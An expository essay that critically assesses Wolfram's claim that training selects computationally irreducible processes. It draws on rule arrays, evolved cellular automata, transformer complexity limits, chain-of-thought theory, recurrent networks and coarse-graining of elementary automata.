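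Rule 30 is one of these functions. To engineer an array for it, Wolfram started from the formula given earlier, left + own + right + own × right. The And function does the multiplication, and Xor does the addition. He drew the calculation as a diagram and turned the diagram into an array whose steps anyone can follow. For the inputs 0, 1 and 1, the product is 1 and the total is 3, which is odd, so the output is 1. This array is considerably larger than the ones he found by mutation, and even larger compared with the two smallest arrays that compute rule 30. He could see no structure in the smaller arrays. He notes that the same is true of sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order, where the designs people can understand are usually bigger than the best ones.

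Wolfram infers from such comparisons that training selects behaviour rather than building mechanisms. Simple programs behave in a great variety of complicated ways, and training samples these until it finds one that "happens to work".

The Boolean arrays support only part of this. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a reader can trace all of them through a minimal array in an afternoon and then predict everything it does. The small arrays aren't divided into parts with separate jobs, probably because an array with no spare elements has to use the same ones for several purposes. This makes them hard to read, as it does with very compressed computer code, but it doesn't make them irreducible. The readable array is also clearer partly because of the diagram beside it.

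### The two roles of irreducibility

Wolfram holds that computational irreducibility makes learning possible but also rules out any short account of how the finished system gets its result. A search can move in many directions, one for each element it might change. If the effects of those changes were closely related, a search blocked in one direction would probably be blocked in all of them. He argues that because the underlying processes are irreducible, the effects are effectively random, so the search can nearly always make progress in some direction.

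As a contrast, he also experiments with steepest descent, which tests every possible switch and makes the best one instead of switching a random element. An n × n array has n² possible switches, and testing each takes about n² cell updates, so a single training step in a 50 × 50 array takes more than six million updates. On the step-like function, where random mutation had succeeded, steepest descent quickly got stuck from almost any starting array. Wolfram attributes this to the method judging each switch separately, when progress may require several switches together.

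So some randomness in the search helps, but it is harder to tell whether irreducibility supplies it. When Wolfram looked for three-colour automata with a lifetime of exactly 50, most of his 100 runs got stuck close to the target, even though suitable rules exist. With four colours, most runs reached the target. The larger number of possible rules, about 10³⁸ instead of about 10¹², seems to have made the difference, since there's no reason to think that the automata had become more irreducible.

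Wolfram acknowledges that too much randomness is also a problem, because a search needs some regularity to guide it. Bocchese, Giacobbo and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Emergent Models* with Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton. They kept its rule unchanged and searched for starting patterns that would make it add a fixed number to its input. Pure guessing did almost as well as an evolutionary search, because small changes to the starting pattern didn't produce correspondingly small changes in the result. Step-by-step improvement can only beat guessing if candidates similar to a good one tend to be good too, which is a form of predictability.

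Learning can also succeed without any irreducibility. In the earlier example of gradient descent with one weight, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its goal by 0.6, so the distance falls from 2 to 1.2 to 0.72 and is 2 × 0.6ᵗ after t steps. Training works, and this formula predicts all of it. Wolfram could fairly reply that a single weight can't learn anything interesting. His claim would then be that rich tasks need irreducibility, but living for exactly 50 steps isn't a rich task.

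### Whether complicated means irreducible

Wolfram doesn't prove that any of his trained systems is irreducible. He writes that training uses "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes". This expectation comes from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, and the essay supports it with pictures of the systems that look complicated.

A pattern that looks random can still have a computational shortcut. An array made entirely of Xor elements and started from a random row produces what looks like static. But Xor adds its inputs and keeps only whether the sum is odd or even, so all the steps together form one linear map, just as the layers of a neural network would without activation functions. A computer can therefore jump ahead with the same kind of shortcut that works for rule 90. Adding And elements breaks the linearity, but we can't tell from a picture how many it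 takes before no useful shortcut remains.

The training method also adds disorder. It keeps every switch that doesn't make the result worse, so elements with no influence on the result keep flipping at random throughout training. Wolfram's maps of the arrays show large regions where a switch would change nothing. Much of the apparent randomness in the choice of rules could therefore be a by-product of training. This doesn't explain the tangled patterns of cells that the arrays produce when they run, which are Wolfram's main evidence, but it means that a disordered array can contain a fairly orderly computation.

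Irreducibility is also hard to apply formally to a trained rule array, because Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns how the work grows with the number of steps, and the array has a fixed number of steps. If the input is one black cell in a row of 50, there are only 50 possible inputs, and a table with 50 entries predicts every answer. The automaton with a lifetime of 40 is an even clearer case. Every row is white from the 40th step onwards, so its long-run behavior from that starting cell is trivial to predict. When training succeeds, the output also has a shortcut by construction, because anyone can predict the array's answer for x by computing f(x), where f is the function the array learned.

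Wolfram's best reply would be to shift his claim from a single run to the whole space of rules, and ask whether anyone can look at an unfamiliar rule and tell what it will do. His work on evolution includes a three-colour rule whose pattern alternates between repetitive and random-looking stretches, with no sign that it will ever end, and then dies out after 10,863 steps. For cellular automata in general, no program can always tell whether a pattern will die out. This would count seriously against a theory meant to predict behaviour from arbitrary rules or weights. But trained systems aren't arbitrary, because training has selected them for doing something in particular. Testing Wolfram's claim would require measuring how the computation needed to predict trained arrays grows with their size, which he doesn't do.

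*A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (Noronha, October 2026) shows that very simple rules are enough, in principle, for irreducibility. It assigns rules 36, 37 and 5 to neighbouring cells in a fixed order that repeats along the row. Each rule treats left and right alike, and on its own each soon settles into a frozen or oscillating pattern. Together they reproduce rule 110 exactly, and so can carry out any computation. Three cells represent one cell of rule 110, with 100 for white and 000 for black, and three steps represent one step. If every cell of rule 110 is black, for example, each block of three goes from 000 to 011, then to 100, and stays at 100. This matches rule 110, which turns a black cell white when both its neighbours are black.

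So a rule array doesn't need complicated rules to be capable of universal computation. But Noronha designed this arrangement, so the result doesn't show what training would produce. Someone who saw only the mixture of three rules, without the code, might well conclude, wrongly, that it had no compact description. When Noronha started the system from random rows of at least 256 cells, between 91 and 100 per cent of the runs settled into following the code.

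People have drawn general conclusions from evolved cellular automata before. Norman Packard used a genetic algorithm, a search that mutates and recombines a population of candidates, to evolve rules for a computational task. His results seemed to show that evolution favours rules near the boundary between order and chaos. According to *Emergence* (2025), a review of emergence across the sciences, Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues contested this conclusion, and the broader conjecture that computational capacity always peaks at such a boundary turned out to be false.

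### Simple solutions and strict goals

The search sometimes missed simple solutions, such as the single element of rule 146. Wolfram regards this as support for his view, since it shows that training doesn't select for solutions people can understand. In his work on evolution he goes further and argues that the complexity can be unavoidable. He searched all of the roughly two billion two-colour rules in which a cell looks at two neighbours on each side. About 75 million of them produce patterns that die out, and the longest lifetime is 308 steps. The patterns that last for more than 100 steps are all ornate, so the set contains no simpler patterns that last as long. This is good evidence about that set of rules, but it doesn't carry over to rule arrays, where one well-placed element is enough. Even within the set, Wolfram remarks that the pattern with a lifetime of 151 steps looks as if it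 might have been built on purpose.

Wolfram's experiments of November 2025 show that the goal makes a large difference. In one, he asked for four colours to appear equally often in the row after 50 steps. Some of the rules he found keep the colours equal at every step. Others make them equal at step 50 but at no step near it, so these rules just happen to work. This suggests that running a system beyond its training conditions to see whether it still succeeds is a better test than looking at pictures.

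He then made the training stricter. At each stage he also did runs with a few cells altered at random, and kept a mutation only if neither the normal run nor any of the altered runs got worse. The exact solutions that survived commonly looked simple. He wrote that requiring a robust, exact solution "forces out" computational irreducibility. When he allowed even small errors, complicated behaviour soon returned. He also compressed the patterns with a standard program. On average, their compressed size rose early in training, peaked and then fell as the rules approached their goal. He concluded that the earlier lifetime goal, surviving for 50 steps, is presumably too loose to force out the irreducibility.

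That is a large concession, because lifetimes supplied many of the 2024 examples. It also bears on the objection that the toy tasks lack the structure of natural data. A network can get many photographs or sentences right at once by capturing their regularities, but a lifetime of 50 steps has no comparable regularities to capture. In 2024 Wolfram reasoned that if training uses irreducible processes even for very simple problems, it is unlikely to avoid them for harder ones. His later results suggest that a more demanding goal can instead leave less room for behaviour that merely happens to work. But real networks seldom reach zero error, and Wolfram expects "gratuitous complexity" whenever adaptation stops short of its goal. His account doesn't settle which effect is stronger in a large network.

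*Emergent Models*, by Bocchese and four colleagues, provides the clearest counterexample. Three of the five work at Wolfram's own institute. They evolved one-dimensional automata with four cell values to do arithmetic. The input x is a marked cell x places from a fixed origin, and the answer is the position of the rightmost marked cell when the automaton halts. Training adjusts 60 entries of the rule and 10 cells of the starting row, a total of 140 bits. The search mutates and recombines a population of 40,000 candidates, scores them mainly on their final answers, and never rewards any particular way of reaching those answers.

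The researchers trained the automata on whole numbers up to 30 and tested them up to 1,000. Every run gave perfect answers over the whole range for all five functions of a single number, which included x + 1, x/3 rounded to the nearest whole number, and the remainder when x is divided by 4. When the researchers looked at how the automata worked, they typically found regular geometric patterns. One automaton computes the remainder by repeatedly moving the marker four places to the left until it can't any more. From 30, it moves the marker seven times and stops at 2. This is a narrative explanation in Wolfram's sense, and the process has an obvious shortcut, since the last two binary digits of x give the remainder directly.

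Evolutionary search can therefore produce mechanisms that people can understand, at least when the task follows an exact rule. The conditions were favourable, because the scoring included a small penalty for crowded starting rows and marking numbers by position suits an automaton that treats every position alike. The method failed at multiplying two numbers, getting fewer than 20 per cent of the training examples and fewer than 10 per cent of the test examples right. The researchers can't tell whether the search was too short, the encoding unsuitable or the automaton too limited.

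### Mutation and gradient descent

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together and might well arrive at different kinds of solution from those found by flipping one element at a time. Wolfram did use gradient methods for his ordinary network and his mesh network, and he found the trained networks hard to interpret too. He also showed that a discrete version of backpropagation can estimate which changes to a rule array would help, with far less computation than testing each one. In an appendix to the 2025 essay, he considered other strategies, including making several mutations at once and always taking the best mutation available, and concluded that the choice doesn't matter much to the overall picture.

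But in one of Wolfram's own experiments, on the lifetime problem, steepest descent from a uniform array reached a solution that he calls very "mechanical". Random mutation on the same kind of problem produced tangled solutions. Whether a person could follow the result depended on both the starting array and the search method.

Wolfram's ordinary network is also easier to describe than it looks from plots of its internal values. It has one input, and every neuron is a ReLU, so its output is a series of connected straight lines that bend where a neuron switches on or off. For a network of 100 parameters, a computer can list every bend. Wolfram shows the simplest case, a network with a single intermediate layer, which builds up a function by adding one ramp per neuron.

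## Whether real neural networks compute irreducibly

Wolfram's evidence that training selects irreducible processes comes from systems small enough to draw. A working language model involves several computations of very different lengths. One pass through the network has a fixed number of steps and produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. The model repeats this pass for every token in an answer, and training repeats a similar calculation over a huge number of examples. Any one of these computations could be irreducible even if the others are not.

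Wolfram draws part of this distinction himself. He compares a rule array to a feed-forward network, in which data pass through each layer once, and an ordinary cellular automaton to a recurrent network, which repeatedly applies the same operation to its own output.

### A single pass

In *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* (2023), Wolfram noted that ChatGPT's network produces each token without any loops. GPT-3, the model ChatGPT then used, had 96 main blocks, and every token went through all of them, whether the question was easy or hard. Because the number of steps is fixed, as in a rule array, Zwirn and Delahaye's definition doesn't apply directly. Wolfram also argued that the easier a system is to train, the less sophisticated its computation can be, which is in tension with the claim that training selects irreducible processes. In his 2024 essay, he eased this tension by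 suggesting that training collects small pieces of irreducible computation, and that larger pieces are harder to fit in.

Small pieces do fit. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, prove that a feed-forward ReLU network on a digital computer can exactly reproduce essentially any circuit, with about as many neurons as the circuit has gates. For rule 30, two layers per step are enough:

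h = ReLU(1 − own − right)

new value = ReLU(left + h − 1) + ReLU(1 − left − h)

For the cells 1, 0, 0, h is 1 and the new value is 1 + 0 = 1, as the rule requires. At two layers per step, a plain network of 96 layers could run rule 30 for 48 steps. It couldn't run the rule this way for a thousand steps, however wide its layers were.

To say anything general about a network of fixed depth, complexity theorists let the input grow instead. A transformer with fixed weights can in theory read a text of any length n. It turns each token into a list of numbers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position collect information from the others:

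result at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here vⱼ is the information at position j, and the score sᵢⱼ measures how relevant it is to position i. If there are two positions with scores 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. A longer text adds positions, but the number of layers stays the same.

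The class TC⁰ captures this kind of shallow computation. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of fixed depth, one for each input length n, can solve it using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it counts the operations that must happen one after another.

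Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers reading n positions stay within TC⁰ if their numbers have on the order of log n bits. Such proofs replace each part of a layer with a small circuit. The hardest part is the sum over all positions, which majority gates can compute in constant depth. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0*, extended the result to numbers whose length grows like any fixed power of n, so the limit isn't just due to crude rounding. A survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, reports that transformers are weaker still with a constant number of bits, partly because a position can no longer spread its attention evenly over a long text.

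Whether these theorems put any ordinary problem out of reach depends on the conjecture that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Chiang gives the example of formulas such as (0 and not 1) or (not 0 and 1). A transformer can check that such a formula is properly written, whatever its length. Working out whether it is true is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, so a transformer can't do it for all formulas in a single pass unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. Nobody has proved that they differ, or even that some problem a computer can solve in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. The refutations of autumn 2026 are a reason for some caution about a conjecture of this sort.

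Membership in TC⁰ limits only the depth of a computation, so it doesn't provide the kind of shortcut that matters for irreducibility, which has to reduce the total work. A transformer compares each of its n positions with the others, which takes about n² comparisons per layer, and the circuit that simulates it may be larger than the transformer. The theorem does show that the longest chain of dependent steps in a pass doesn't grow with the input. If one transformer could compute in a single pass the result of n steps of rule 110, for every n and every starting row, then rule 110 would have an enormous parallel speed-up, which most experts think it doesn't have.

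A shallow computation can still be unintelligible. In 1997 Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) can compute, but whose outputs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish from random. Wolfram could therefore be right that a trained network has no narrative explanation, even if no part of a single pass through it is irreducible.

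### What training finds within those limits

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the behaviour of trained transformers with seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks with inputs of size 8 to 256. They counted a task as solved at a given size if at least one training run reached 90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. If TC⁰ were the only limit, 17 of the 19 tasks should have been easy, but this prediction matched the results on only 10. For five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off, it matched the results on 4 of 17 tasks.

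Majority and parity show the gap most clearly. The transformers learned to tell whether most of the bits in a list were 1, and with suitable settings they could still do so on lists eight times longer than any in training. They failed to learn whether the number of 1s was odd, even on their training examples, though TC⁰ circuits can compute this easily. Altabaa and colleagues describe a likely reason, which Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin worked out in 2024. Flipping any one of n bits changes the parity, but on average only about √n of the bits would change the majority if flipped. When a function is more sensitive to its input, the regions of low loss that training has to find are narrower and more isolated.

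Parity can be computed with a running total, so it is far from irreducible. But in rule 30, the effect of changing one cell also spreads through the pattern, so a network would probably have the same difficulty learning to imitate it for many steps. This is some evidence that gradient descent steers transformers away from the functions that irreducible processes tend to compute. It leaves open whether a network computes an insensitive function by simple means.

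### How much of a pass is dispensable

In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of some open-weight language models, with a little retraining, before scores on question-answering tests fell much. This suggests that not every layer in those models performs a step that all the later ones need. In 2022 Tal Schuster and colleagues let a model skip its remaining layers for a token once a measure of confidence in its prediction was high enough, which made the model up to three times faster with little loss of quality. Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, from 2019, has half the layers of BERT, the model it imitates, and scored 97 per cent as high on a standard set of language tests.

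These networks clearly did more computation than those tests required. But halving the layers reduces the computation only by a constant factor, which doesn't count against irreducibility as it is defined. The replacements are also approximate, and their average score can be high even if they fail on the inputs that need the most computation. A distilled network may also be as hard to understand as the original.

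Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) argued earlier, in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, that depth is necessary. They conjectured that deep networks succeed because real-world data have a large logical depth that no number of processors can reduce. They reasoned that if all polynomial-time problems had fast parallel solutions, about 30 layers should be enough for an input of a billion bits, because log₂ 10⁹ is about 30. Yet networks with over 1,200 layers were still improving. The calculation leaves out constant factors and higher powers of the logarithm, either of which could turn 30 into thousands. Extra layers can also make a network easier to train, and the success of layer removal suggests that a trained network doesn't need all of them.

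### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network can run for any number of steps, so irreducibility applies to it directly. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights are Turing-complete. The network can store a whole memory in the digits of one neuron's value. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) uses a standard encoding that writes each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the base-4 digit 3. The memory 1, 0 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. To put a 0 in front, the network divides by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 0.453125. To remove it, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1, which gives 0.8125 again.

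This requires unlimited precision. Each bit of memory uses two binary digits, and an ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for 12 bits of memory. Cabessa and Strozecki recount that networks whose neurons can only be on or off are equivalent to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states. They also note that noise in the values can reduce a network to that level or below. A network with fixed precision also has finitely many states, so without new input it must eventually repeat itself. But 1,000 neurons with 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so in practice it may never do so. Neither theorem establishes how a trained network behaves.

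*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) studies processes in which each state is a function of the previous one, sₜ = fₜ(sₜ₋₁), using a measurable quantity, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ. A small difference between two states grows or shrinks roughly like e^(λt), so the process is chaotic if λ is positive, and small disturbances die out if λ is negative.

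Their method guesses all T states together and then corrects the guess:

1. At every step, compare the guessed state with the one that f gives from the guessed state before it.
2. Replace f near the guess by a linear approximation, and use it to correct all the states together. Linear maps can combine in pairs, so with enough processors this takes time of order log T.
3. Repeat until the states agree with f.

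If λ is negative, early errors shrink away. Under some further conditions, the number of corrections then grows only like log T, and the total time like (log T)². If λ is positive, a small early error grows large, and the method may need as many corrections as there are steps.

For the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with an exponent of λ = 1.02, a run of 30,000 steps took 30,000 corrections, so the method saved nothing. The researchers also ran an observer, a stable system that reconstructs the Lorenz state from partial measurements. With an exponent of −6.28, it took three corrections. The difference between chaotic and stable systems isn't always so large. Chua's circuit, a chaotic electronic circuit with an exponent of only 0.02, took 697 corrections.

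A parallel method of this kind finishes sooner but doesn't reduce the total work. But if disturbances to the process die out, we can use that same property to reduce the work too. Suppose λ is −0.5 and differences shrink at that rate from every state. After 28 steps, any difference is about a million times smaller, since e^(−14) is roughly 10⁻⁶. To find the millionth state to that accuracy, we can start from any reasonable state 28 steps before the end and skip the earlier steps.

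A positive Lyapunov exponent doesn't prove that a computation is irreducible. The chaotic logistic map has an exponent of ln 2, yet a formula gives its nth value directly. Gonzalez and colleagues' method also solves any linear process with a single correction, whatever its exponent.

Predictable networks run much faster on parallel hardware, which gives engineers a reason to prefer them. Gonzalez and colleagues point to a recurrent language model with seven billion parameters whose designers limited the size of its weight matrices, which made parallel training fast. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will share its limits. This selection for parallelism happens before training begins and works against long chains of dependent steps. Wolfram's experiments involve no such selection, since he never rewards a rule array for being easy to run in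 parallel.

### Generated text

A language model can get around the limits of its fixed depth by writing out intermediate steps, known as chain of thought, because every token it produces becomes part of its next input. How much this adds depends on the number of tokens. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that for an input of length n, about log n tokens add little, but if the number can grow like any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

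In the proof, the transformer writes a record of the Turing machine's run. To find the symbol the machine is reading, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the current position on the tape, then finds the machine's last visit to that position and reads the symbol it wrote there. The theorem assumes numbers with about log n bits and a simplified form of attention that is split equally among the highest-scoring positions. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them.

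*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that even a slightly longer chain of thought lets transformers solve more problems. For any reasonable r(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, some yes-or-no problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens but not with about r(n). For example, some can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with n. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem. A transformer with t tokens can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in at most about t³ steps, which is enough to separate t tokens from t⁹. The proof then narrows this gap by padding inputs with meaningless symbols. If r and r^(1+ε) tokens solved the same problems, padding would show that r^(1+2ε) tokens did too, and so on up to r⁹, which contradicts the first result.

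This theorem about missing shortcuts doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about complexity. Like the time hierarchy theorem, it shows that some hard problems exist, but not that people ever ask a chatbot to solve one. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that people do. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuits of polynomial size can solve it in a depth that grows like a power of log n, where n is the input size. Assuming that some polynomial-time problems are inherently serial, they propose that these include predicting cellular automata, simulating many moving bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions. They argue that progress on such problems requires more sequential steps, not just more processors.

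They name Wolfram's irreducibility as one of the ideas behind their work, and in places they make a claim as strong as his, that rule 110 allows no shortcuts. The results they rely on show only that predicting rule 110 is P-complete. They are more careful about practice, conceding that a parallel method may handle most of the cases that occur, or give an answer that is accurate enough. They also prove that running many steps in sequence doesn't guarantee that a model can solve inherently serial problems. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise over hundreds or thousands of passes, but if a single pass is within TC⁰, the whole computation is too, however many passes the model makes.

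A language model is most likely to carry out a long irreducible computation in the text it generates, but the length of an answer is poor evidence that it has done so. A model might add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, even though the formula 100 × 101 / 2 gives the same sum, 5,050, directly.

### The training run

Training is also sequential, because each step starts from the weights the previous step left. Its outcome can depend heavily on the settings. In the earlier example with one weight, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its goal by 1 − 8η, where η is the learning rate. The factor there was 0.6, which corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent of ln 0.6, about −0.51. If η is above 0.25, the distance grows at every step and training fails.

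In that example, the boundary between success and failure is a single number. In *The Boundary of Neural Network Trainability Is Fractal* (2024), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein mapped the boundary for small networks with two adjustable settings, such as separate learning rates for two layers. In every configuration he tested, it was a fractal, with new detail appearing at magnifications of more than ten billion. Near this boundary, a tiny change in a learning rate can determine whether training succeeds, much as a tiny change in a number can determine whether it belongs to the Mandelbrot set.

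A fractal boundary makes some training runs very hard to predict, but only those near the boundary, and only if nobody finds a simpler way to describe it. Some fractals do have shortcuts, including the one that rule 90 produces from a single black cell. Sensitivity to the starting weights is also inconclusive, because averages such as the loss can still follow much the same course when those weights differ.

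Complexity theorists have also studied how hard it is to find the best possible weights. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even for a network of three simple on-off neurons, deciding whether any weights fit a list of examples is NP-complete, which means as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Kratsios and colleagues cite a growing literature of related results. These theorems still hold after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because whether P equals NP is still open, though there is now less reason to think that the search needs fully exponential time.

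These theorems don't show that a typical training run is irreducible. They are about finding the best weights for every possible list of examples, including lists built to encode a difficult puzzle, whereas irreducibility concerns where one procedure ends up on one data set. Gradient descent doesn't have to find the best weights, and anyone can find out where it ends by running it, with a modest amount of computation per step. NP-complete problems can also be solved in many practical cases. 3-SAT is NP-complete, for example, but solvers handle large 3-SAT problems from industry.

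For some models, we can compute the result of training without running every step. If the output depends linearly on the weights and the loss is the squared error over all the examples, each step of gradient descent multiplies the difference between the current weights and the best weights by the same matrix M. After a million steps, the difference is M^1,000,000 times the original one. Repeated squaring finds that power with 25 matrix multiplications, which takes much less computation than running every step when the steps far outnumber the weights. This shortcut works even though training in general is hard in the worst case.

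A training run on an easy problem can also have no shortcut, if the procedure takes a complicated route to a simple answer. As with rule arrays, the test would be to measure how the computation needed to predict the result grows with the number of training steps. Gonzalez and colleagues say their analysis covers iterative optimisation, so the Lyapunov exponent of a training run would be a place to start.

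The theorems and the beliefs that people add to them line up as follows:

| Computation | Proved | Only conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of a transformer | It stays within TC⁰, even at high precision | Some polynomial-time problems lie outside TC⁰ |
| Feed-forward network of any depth | Suitable weights can reproduce essentially any circuit | Training tends to produce networks that run irreducible processes |
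| Recurrent network | It is Turing-complete with rational weights and unlimited precision, and a finite automaton with fixed precision | Trained networks have no shortcut on ordinary inputs |
| State space model with a negative Lyapunov exponent | Parallel computation takes time of order (log T)², under further conditions | Chaotic models have no fast parallel method of another kind |
| Sampling from a diffusion model | It stays within TC⁰ if each pass does | It therefore can't solve inherently serial problems, if they exist |
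| Generated text | Polynomially many tokens give the power of polynomial time, and slightly more tokens solve strictly more problems | Everyday mathematics and planning need long chains of steps |
| Training run | Finding perfect weights is NP-complete even for tiny networks, while linear models have a shortcut | Typical runs of large networks have no substantial shortcut |

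## What can be predicted at a coarser scale

A theory of an irreducible process doesn't have to predict everything the process does. The argument's third premise is that a general theory would need shortcuts through the irreducible processes themselves. Whether that is true depends on how much detail the theory has to predict. The standard test case is a gas.

Sornette and Osorio (2010) estimate in *Prediction* that an office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and note that nobody can predict the path of any one molecule beyond a few collisions. Yet the air's pressure p follows a simple law, pV = nRT, where V is the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant.

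A short calculation shows why the law survives the disorder. Suppose a molecule of mass m moves back and forth at speed v between two walls a distance L apart. It hits the right-hand wall once every 2L/v seconds, and each hit delivers a momentum of 2mv, so its average push on the wall is 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L. Adding up the pushes of all the molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure, and multiplying by the volume then gives

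pV = the sum of mv² over all the molecules

The pressure therefore depends on the molecules only through their total kinetic energy. Collisions make the individual paths impossible to track, but they don't change this total, and in a large gas the energy stays evenly spread over the three directions of space. Since temperature measures the average kinetic energy per molecule, the total is proportional to nT.

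In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) uses the gas to argue that Wolfram's message about irreducibility is misleading. The example shows that irreducible systems can have laws, but Wolfram accepts this and uses the same gas to illustrate his pockets of reducibility. Sornette also says that irreducibility reflects a failure to identify the relevant variables. That is too strong, because the time hierarchy theorem rules out a general shortcut for universal computation for any choice of variables.

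### Coarse-graining a cellular automaton

In a cellular automaton, researchers can check exactly whether a coarser law exists. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld did this for the 256 elementary rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), reported the first results, and Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), gave the full account. Their method has three steps:

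1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which replaces each block with a single coarse cell and so discards some of the detail.
3. Look for a coarse rule g that updates the coarse cells correctly in every case.

If f is the original rule, "correctly" means that for any three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃,

P(fᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = g(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

On the left, the original rule runs for N steps to produce the new middle block, and then P projects that block to one cell. On the right, P first projects the three blocks, and then the coarse rule runs once. The two sides agree exactly, so no error builds up and t coarse steps can replace tN original steps.

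An easy example is rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black one step earlier. We group the cells into blocks of two, and P maps an all-black block to a black coarse cell and any other block to a white one. Three neighbouring blocks contain six cells. After two steps, the third cell is black only if cells 1 to 5 were all black, and the fourth only if cells 2 to 6 were. The middle block is therefore all black exactly when all six cells were black, that is, when all three coarse cells were black. So the coarse cells also follow rule 128.

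The same projection fails for rule 30. After two steps, the middle block of 00, 00, 00 is still 00, so its coarse cell is white. The middle block of 00, 00, 10 becomes 11, so its coarse cell is black. Both starting rows project to white, white, white, so no coarse rule can give the right answer for both.

Coarse-graining alone reduces the work only by a constant factor of about N², because there are N times fewer cells and N times fewer steps. It saves more than that only if the coarse rule's behavior can be predicted without running every step. Rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's first rule arrays, is an example. It produces seemingly random patterns, but if P marks only the all-black blocks of three cells, its coarse rule is rule 128, under which a black stretch loses one cell at each end per step. Suppose a solid stretch of 303 black cells exactly fills 101 blocks in a row of rule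 146, with no other all-black blocks next to it. We can predict, without simulating the disorder around it, that none of its blocks will still be all black after 51 coarse steps, or 153 original ones. Israeli and Goldenfeld show that a small change to the starting row can alter the detailed pattern over an ever wider area without affecting the coarse one.

### Which rules have a coarser description

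Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including rule 110, which is universal. Their search of projections onto two colours was exhaustive only for blocks of up to four cells. They reached 240 by also using larger blocks and coarse rules with more than two colours.

The 16 failures are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 30 is Wolfram's standard example of irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they failed only because they lacked the computing power to search larger blocks. Failing to coarse-grain a rule isn't evidence that the rule is irreducible, since rule 154 belongs to the class of rules whose patterns become periodic or nested.

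Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched every pair of elementary rules with blocks of up to seven cells. Blocks of seven allow 2¹²⁸ projections, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far too many to try one at a time. Their program instead assigns colours to the blocks one by one and checks the equation as soon as it can. When the equation fails, the program drops every projection that begins with the same choices. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six cells. Their search left 20 rules without a coarse-graining, the original 16 and four others for which Israeli and Goldenfeld had already found coarse-grainings of some kind.

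Krzysztof Magiera and Witold Dzwinel also reached blocks of seven cells, with an algorithm that doesn't fix the coarse rule in advance. *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found* (Dzwinel and Magiera, 2015) reported that some of the 256 rules are irreducible. But a search that stops at a certain block size can't prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at all. Five years later, Song and Grochow still listed two problems as open: whether the 16 failures have any coarse-graining, and how to find a method that could settle this.

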